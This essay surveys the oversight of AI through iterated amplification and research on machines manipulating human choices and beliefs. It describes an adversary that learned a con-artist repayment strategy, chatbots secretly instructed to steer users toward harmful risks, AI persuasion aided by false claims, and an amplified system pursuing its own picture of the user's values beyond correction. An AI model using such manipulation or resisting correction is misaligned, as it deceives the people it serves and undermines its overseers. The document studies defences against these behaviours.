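William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), calls this low-bandwidth oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of the material as she can. She can use her ordinary judgement, but if a single argument corrupts her, she can pass it on to everyone she works with.

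A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so a limit of 20 bits would allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different messages. If the group used a vocabulary of 1,024 words, each word would take 10 bits and each message would be two words long. Christiano estimates that one person spending 30 seconds on each message could get through about 200,000 a year, and ten people about 2 million.

| Limit | Length of message | Possible messages | Time for ten people to test them all |
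|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | One word | 1,024 | Less than a day |
| 20 bits | Two words | 1,048,576 | About six months |
| 30 bits | Three words | 1,073,741,824 | More than 500 years |

With two words, the testers could show a volunteer every possible message and see whether any did harm. With three, there would be too many messages to test them all. Christiano would feel fairly safe with 10⁸ messages (about 27 bits) and quite unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but he doesn't know where in between attacks would begin. These figures are his intuitions about a thoughtful, well-briefed researcher, not the result of a search. Saunders converts the range to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English. That is more than the two to ten words needed when choosing from a list, because ordinary sentences are partly predictable.

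Christiano's own measure of complexity is higher for less predictable questions. Let µ(Q) be the probability that a well-meaning person who picks questions at random would pick Q. The complexity of Q in bits is −log₂ µ(Q). At most 1,048,576 questions can have a complexity of 20 bits or less, since each has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰ and their probabilities can't add up to more than one.

He assumes that half the time, the person picks a question by choosing a larger one and then taking one of the N smaller questions it splits into. The probability of a smaller question is therefore at least the total probability of all the larger questions that lead to it, divided by 2N. Suppose N is 16 and 64 larger questions, each with a complexity of 20 bits, all lead to "When did [a] happen?" Its probability is at least 64 × 2⁻²⁰ ÷ 32 = 2⁻¹⁹, so its complexity is at most 19 bits, which is lower than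 that of the larger questions. If only 32 larger questions led to it, the upper limit would be 20 bits, so it might not be any simpler. Splitting helps when the smaller question reveals little about which larger question it came from.

### What doesn't fit into a short message

Some abilities are lost when a task is split up so that nobody sees all of it. Christiano gives the example of translation, which he credits to Dai. A person who knows French can translate a sentence without being able to say how, so a group whose members each see only a word or two will translate it worse. If the task is split far enough, the group may not know French at all and can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss if the group can still learn to use outside help safely, for example by consulting a human translator.

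A nurse can sometimes tell from the doorway that a patient is getting worse, before any single reading is abnormal. Ten people who each saw one reading would miss it. She may recognise a fraudulent letter in the same way, from a friendliness that no single sentence would reveal. Splitting the letter among several readers could therefore keep them from being persuaded by it, but also keep them from noticing the fraud.

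Careful work can recover some of what is lost. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two players disagree about what a picture shows and try to convince a judge who can't see it. One player says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this with claims about lines and angles, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. But a picture is made of pixels, and nobody has found equally simple facts that would settle whether the nurse owes loyalty to a distant mind.

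Saunders also points out that if each person can receive only a fixed set of messages, someone could list her answers to all of them and replace her with the list. Any wisdom the group has about ethics must therefore come from how it combines the listed answers, so its designers would need to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to spell it out beforehand, which Dai said nobody could yet do. Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he understood that it relied on short messages.

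A group of trustworthy people can still act in an untrustworthy way. Christiano imagines one member asking what the user wants and another asking which action best serves those wants. Each question is harmless by itself, but the group is now pursuing its own rough picture of the user's values and may no longer accept correction. He thinks avoiding this will take theoretical progress. He has since concluded that the splitting procedure can't work by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible. *Towards formalizing universality*, a later post, leaves open whether even a large team can carry out every effective kind of reasoning, or whether some kinds are beyond human understanding.

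Christiano describes a kind of argument that splitting might not catch. It convinces a person, still convinces her when she examines a summary of how it did so, and convinces her again when she examines a summary of that, yet it could be wrong at every level. He couldn't think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that passed so many checks should be called an attack.

The nurse could try a small version of this by writing out the essay's argument in steps and asking a different friend about each one, without saying where the argument leads. A friend who hears only "Do you owe something to anyone who thinks like you?" isn't frightened or flattered by the conclusion. The method would fail if each step sounded fine alone but a word changed meaning from one step to another.

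### Isolation and delay

Dai mentions that a person could defend against deliberate manipulation without any philosophy by cutting off all outside contact, including contact with other people, since an AI might be speaking through them. He rejects this defence because a person who hears from nobody can't develop morally. Isolation would also leave the nurse with no one to talk her out of the argument if she thought of it herself. The religious group used isolation for its own purposes when it kept her from her friends for a weekend.

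Christiano suggested a milder approach, in which people could decline to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good and base any new moral conclusions on sources they had chosen carefully. The nurse could read the essay out of interest without treating it as moral evidence. This approach fails if her chosen sources share a mistake. A warning sign would be that everyone she trusts agrees on a question that divides sensible people elsewhere.

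People give up less by waiting than by isolating themselves. Christiano would like society to put off its hardest moral questions until the most rapid technological change is over, though he worries that people will go on arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them. The nurse's rule of making no irreversible decision within a month of first hearing an argument applies the same idea on a small scale. The delay gives excitement time to fade and critics time to answer, and an argument that works only on someone who is tired or rushed will probably stop being persuasive.

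Delay does little to protect the nurse from a patient persuader, who can move her by steps too small to count as decisions. It can also mislead her if she spends the month among people who already accept the argument. Suppose 1,000 people start reading a ten-step argument, and at each step a fifth of those remaining object and leave. About 107 finish, and they agree with all of it. If the nurse joins the discussion at the end of the month, she will meet about a hundred thoughtful people who can answer most of her questions, and hardly anyone who can tell her where the argument goes wrong.

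A month is also too long to wait in an emergency, so she would need an exception for dangers that other people can confirm. The rule would fail if she used the exception for a danger she knew about only from the argument.

### Arguments that a person can't refute

At the end of the month, the nurse may still be unable to say what is wrong with the essay. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) argues that she needn't act on it. When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and went on to read the replies to them. Later he read other cranks and couldn't answer their arguments either, but their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and went back to trusting the professors.

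Alexander gives a reason from probability. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 1% chance that she owes distant minds her loyalty, and that a true argument for such a claim would convince her 90% of the time. If a false argument would convince her only 30% of the time, being convinced should raise her estimate to about 3%:

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

If a false argument would also convince her 90% of the time, her estimate should stay at 1%. A skilled persuader raises the success rate of false arguments, so the better the persuader, the less she learns from being persuaded. This reasoning applies to Dai's optimised conversation even if nobody can find the false step. It also applies to a rebuttal from an equally skilled source, so she is left with what she believed at the start.

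The rule suits claims about distant superintelligences well because nothing in the nurse's life will show whether a claim about minds in other possible worlds is true. An argument about how to repair a tap, by contrast, can soon be tested by trying the repair. Alexander lists the simulation argument and Pascal's mugging among ideas that he has never heard anyone coherently refute and never seen anyone fully live by.

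He admits that people who refuse strange conclusions will also refuse true ones, and he thinks only those who take arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong. He notes that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds strange. Trusting experts has dangers too. A law student commenting on the essay had studied compulsory sterilisation in the United States and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent, and he gave no reasons. A citizen might have sided with Butler out of distrust for clever arguments, but deferring to respected authorities would have led them to accept sterilisation.

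Alexander applies the rule mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and he trusts his own reasoning in most other matters. The nurse could also consider what she would have to do if she accepted an argument. Her colleague's case against eating meat rested partly on facts about farms that she could check, and she could have gone back to eating meat if she had changed her mind. Accepting the essay's argument would mean becoming loyal to minds she can't observe, and she might then no longer want to reverse that decision. She can find the essay interesting and admit that she has no answer to it without changing how she lives.

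If she applied the rule too widely, she would be like the man who tells his AI to block everything that might change his mind. To test for this, she could ask herself each year which arguments had changed something she does. If none had, and she had heard good arguments about matters she could check, she would be using the rule to protect her opinions from correction.

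## Measured attacks on human choice and the protections tested against them

The nurse's rules about arguments assume that a skilled persuader could influence her more than she would like. Researchers have measured how much machines can influence people, and a few have also tested protections. Every attacker in these experiments could show people something, such as a picture, a reward or a paragraph of text, and most could also learn from how people responded. A distant superintelligence can do neither, so most of the results apply only to a superintelligence that can reach her.

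### Training a machine to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave an early demonstration with three simple computer games. They built an attacker for each game in the same way:

1. People play an ordinary version of the game, and the computer records their choices.
2. A neural network, which the researchers call the learner model, uses these records to learn to predict a player's next choice.
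3. A second AI, the adversary, practises on the learner model until it knows what to show a player to get the choices the researchers want. Practising on real people would take too long.
4. The trained adversary plays against new people.

In one game, a player repeatedly chooses between two squares on a screen. Each time, she sees either a smiling face, which earns her a cent, or a sad face, which earns nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will pay. It tries to make her favour one square, say the left, but it can't do this by putting more rewards there, because each square must have exactly 25 over the whole game.

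The 157 people who played against the adversary chose its preferred square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. In simulated games, the adversary put rewards behind the left square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the right square's rewards when the player was unlikely to see them. When some simulated players tried the right square, got nothing and went back to the left, the adversary immediately put a reward behind the right square. It never misreported the reward behind a square, so a player who checked every result would have found nothing false.

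Another game tested trust. In each of ten rounds, the player receives 20 units of money and can invest some of it with a partner. The investment triples, and the partner decides how much to give back. When the researchers trained the adversary to earn as much as possible as the partner, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It found this strategy, which is much like a confidence trickster's, without being taught it. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The researchers trained another version to make both players' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap between them. The same method can therefore also serve a purpose the player would approve of.

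The remaining game comes closest to an attacker that only simulates its target. A player presses the space bar when she sees a common shape and holds back when she sees a rare one. The common shape appears in nine in ten of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It received no information about the player's responses and relied on a model built from data on 770 other people. Because those people had made more mistakes with the rare shape later in the game, the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

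So an attacker can do some harm to a stranger by studying people like her. But the effect was small, at two extra errors in 350 trials, and the adversary still chose what each player saw.

An adversary is also less effective when it is trained on a poor model of its target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, and tested it on their model of human players in the game with two squares. It got its preferred choice 58.1% of the time, while the adversary trained on human data got 76.4% from the same model. Its advantage over an even split was less than a third as large (8.1 percentage points instead of 26.4). A superintelligence with only a rough idea of how the nurse thinks would have the same difficulty, even if it could reach her.

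The players never had more than a few dollars at stake. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, but he thought its implications might be "quite staggering".

Some people are harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied two of the same games and found that a person's ordinary play predicted how far an adversary would later move them (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.60). About 36% of people resisted, and their earlier play had shown little preference for either option. George and colleagues propose auditing apps for this kind of manipulation. An auditor would fit a small neural network to a user's record of choices, calculate where the user's preference would settle if one option kept giving no reward, and look for drift outside the normal range. This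 might expose a dishonest app, but when someone is frightened by their own reasoning, there is no reward schedule for an auditor to examine.

### Pictures that mislead networks and people

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that the tiny changes to photographs that fool image classifiers also have a slight effect on people. Researchers had long assumed that they had none. In one experiment, the team took photographs that showed neither a cat nor a truck. They altered one copy of each so that neural networks leaned towards "cat" and another so that they leaned towards "truck", then asked people which copy looked more like a cat. The two copies looked almost identical, and people could study them for as long as they liked.

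People tended to agree with the networks. In three experiments of this kind, each with about 390 people, their choices differed from an even split by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. The researchers changed pixel brightness by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and in some images by at most 2.

The researchers had designed the alterations to fool machines, without using anyone's responses to the altered pictures. A weakness in one kind of mind can therefore also exist in another, which helps an attacker that has to practise on a substitute for its target. But the effect appeared because the question had no correct answer. When people look at a picture of a cat under normal conditions, the cat almost entirely determines what they report seeing. The experiments also measured momentary judgements about pictures, not beliefs or values, so they give little reason to fear that a superintelligence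 could control the nurse with an image. A distant one can't show her an image at all.

### How AI out-argued champion debaters

Conversation has much larger effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, and registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI trying to increase their agreement, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

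| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still beat them on average, and no human did better than the AI average by more than chance would explain. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

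The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them practised for about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their old conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they moved people only 1.0 point further than before. That gain could easily have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

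The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The measured difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

Slowing the AI had also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped as well. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up.

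This suggests that if an AI is arguing with the nurse, she could ask for one claim at a time and check each before reading the next, a little like Christiano's plan to limit how much any one person reads. She would lose time, and perhaps useful information. The measure would be failing if she let unchecked claims accumulate because the argument was going so well. The AI would also still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater, since the slowed AI matched the debaters. Nobody has tested letting the listener set the pace.

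In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people from the policy experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, people from the charity experiment received another £1, and neither kind of conversation detectably affected how much they gave.

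An AI that changes someone's opinion in 14 minutes may therefore have little effect on it a year later, but the charity keeps the money she gave that day. This supports the nurse's rule of waiting before she does anything irreversible. It doesn't show that a month is long enough, because the researchers didn't measure how much of the effect remained at that point. They also didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which a patient superintelligence might try.

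The volunteers were paid to take online surveys, and their persuaders were strangers. An AI might do worse against a friend the listener already trusts, or with someone who would rather not talk to it. But these experiments ended in May 2026 and used ordinary language models. A superintelligence in direct contact with the nurse could presumably do better, though the results don't show by how much.

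### Explanations that make wrong answers credible

An attacker may not need a long conversation if the target already relies on an AI for answers. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies an attacker who can change an AI's explanation but not its answer. If a hospital program recommends the wrong drug, for example, the attacker can't change the recommendation but can make it sound well supported.

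More than 200 people rated their trust in AI answers that came with explanations. They trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as right answers with ordinary ones. The most effective persuasive explanations sounded like an expert, citing sources or statistics, keeping a neutral tone, and reasoning in the way people expect in that field. A style that didn't suit the subject made people much more suspicious.

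People were most vulnerable on difficult questions and in fields that depend on facts, such as medicine and business, and less so in mathematics and law. Younger people, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were also easier to mislead. Most participants based their trust on the explanation rather than on what they knew about the subject.

The nurse has learned to be wary of secrecy and threats, but the most misleading explanations here were calm and full of references. If an AI told her, with references, that distant superintelligences probably punish people who ignore them, its calm tone would be no evidence that the claim was true, and she would do better to look up one of the references.

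Fan and colleagues also found that people's trust fell when they caught several misleading explanations in a row and recovered after a run of honest ones. Adjusting trust this way is sensible when a source's honesty varies by chance, but an attacker who controlled the source could exploit it by being honest until the answer mattered, as the adversary did in the trust game.

### A warning before the conversation

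*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a one-paragraph notice explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may then present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, each participant read either the notice or nothing, then talked to an AI about a political question. The AI argued against the participant's view if they had a clear one, and otherwise for a side picked at random.

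Without the notice, people's answers moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 in the AI's direction. The notice reduced the movement by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this gave them no significant extra protection.

About half of the movement remained, so people who have read a warning shouldn't assume they are immune. Orchinik and Rand released the work in September 2026 without peer review. They tested only political questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and a warning might work differently when an AI tries to change a factual belief.

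Reading the notice didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. On a 100-point scale, their trust fell 0.8 points more than that of people who didn't read it, which is compatible with no effect. But someone can trust AI in general and still discount a good argument from it, and every AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade. Orchinik and Rand say others should test how a warning affects persuasion that benefits people.

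The value of a warning depends on whether it weakens honest arguments as much as dishonest ones. Suppose honest and dishonest conversations move people equally far, and a warning halves the effect of both. The warning then does more good than harm only if more than half of the conversations are dishonest. If it weakened honest arguments less than dishonest ones, it could do more good than harm even where dishonesty was rare.

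### Software that points out manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes DISARM, a program that warns people about manipulation during a conversation with an AI. In an experiment, 488 people asked an AI for advice, and the AI had secret instructions to lead them towards something harmful, such as taking large risks when they asked about managing money. For 238 of them, DISARM displayed a notice after the AI's third reply, warning that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, it labelled each manipulative reply as using emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a label to see the tactic, the words used and the hidden aim it might serve.

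People with DISARM shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the AI's goal than people without it. They also considered the AI less ethical and less reliable, and in this case they were right. Everyone in the experiment talked to the manipulative AI, so the results don't show whether the labels would have made people distrust an honest adviser.

The 78% comes from nearly ideal conditions, because DISARM took its labels from the attacker's own plans. Before each reply, the AI chose a tactic and recorded it, and the software passed this on to the user. The researchers also had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but its agreement with human judges was barely better than chance (0.01 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). A hostile superintelligence wouldn't disclose its plans, so the experiment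 shows how much a guard might help if it knew the attacker's tactics, but doesn't show that such a guard can be built.

*AI Watchdog* reports a test of software that had to detect manipulation on its own. A language model, shown to the user as a cartoon dog, looked for five kinds of bad behaviour, including flattery, favouring a brand and pretending to have human feelings. The researchers divided 150 people into five groups and had them plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with an AI that sometimes tried to steer them. One group had no protection. Two groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and two received a warning whenever the software detected one. One group in each pair also had to answer the software's prompts in writing, which was meant to make people stop and think.

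Only warnings given at the moment of manipulation, with no writing required, clearly worked. People who received them followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group with no protection. Those who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either figure. Learning about the tactics beforehand made no significant difference. With only about 30 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

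Even with the best version, people followed more than half of the manipulative recommendations. The figures don't show whether the warnings made anyone reject good advice.

The researchers had asked people to flag any manipulation they noticed, and 80% never flagged anything. The group that resisted best didn't flag significantly more than the others. People flagged the AI's pretence of human feelings in 14% of cases, more often than any other tactic, but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with it. The nurse therefore can't judge how well she is resisting by how much manipulation she notices. She would learn more by comparing what she decided with what she had wanted before the conversation.

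### A three-minute lesson

Training might help people when no monitoring software is running. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (Aydin, 2025) describes a trial of a three-minute lesson called "Think First, Verify Always", which teaches people to reason independently before they respond and to check important information. Aydin, an independent researcher, randomly assigned 151 people to take the lesson or not, then tested their decisions in security scenarios involving AI. Those who took it scored 65.3% and the others scored 57.4%, a difference of about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect.

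That is a good result for a three-minute lesson, but people who took it still missed about a third of the marks. The scores also don't show how long the benefit lasts or whether the lesson makes people doubt sound advice. They don't show whether it would help against a persuader who adapts to the target either, so the trial provides little evidence about protection against a superintelligence, whether or not it can contact people.

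Aydin also gave versions of the lesson to seven language models as instructions. With them, the models almost never adopted false identities. But when the models had to check a false claim against what they already knew, six of the seven repeated it more often than they did without the instructions. One model's rate rose from 56.7% to 78.7%. Aydin suspects that instructions can backfire when a model can't carry out the check. People in the trial didn't show this problem, and the model results aren't evidence about the nurse. Still, she can't verify anything about a distant superintelligence either, so "Verify Always" gives her a reason to leave such claims alone but no way to test them.

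### What simulation alone can do

In every successful attack above, the attacker or the researchers controlled something the target saw. A distant superintelligence might have a far better model of the nurse than any of these researchers had of their volunteers. It might know that one sentence would persuade her to give away her savings. But it can't show her that sentence, or try another if the first one fails. It can choose its own policy, but she can't observe that choice.

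In the game with the common and rare shapes, the adversary predicted strangers well enough to affect them without learning from their responses. This makes it a little more plausible that a distant superintelligence could predict a person from records of other people. An acausal threat also requires the person to predict the superintelligence, and none of these experiments tested that.

The results on persuasion and explanations matter if a superintelligence can talk to the nurse. They also matter today if an ordinary persuader, whether a human or a chatbot, tells her about Roko's argument. A warning might help her in that conversation, but it would probably help less against a superintelligence, which could expect the warning and plan around it. For example, the superintelligence could warn her itself to seem more honest, then direct her suspicion towards friends who disagreed with it.

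No comparable study exists for a threat that the target works out alone. Researchers could test a mild version with a game in which a computer predicts each player's choices and may fine her later. They would not tell her this, but would give her enough information to work out the possibility, then see whether she changed her play. This would let them measure how often people give in to a threat that nobody sent. If the computer issued fines in only half of the games, they could also test whether players can tell a real threat from a bluff when they have no evidence either way. If the case against acausal threats is right, players would do no better than guessing.
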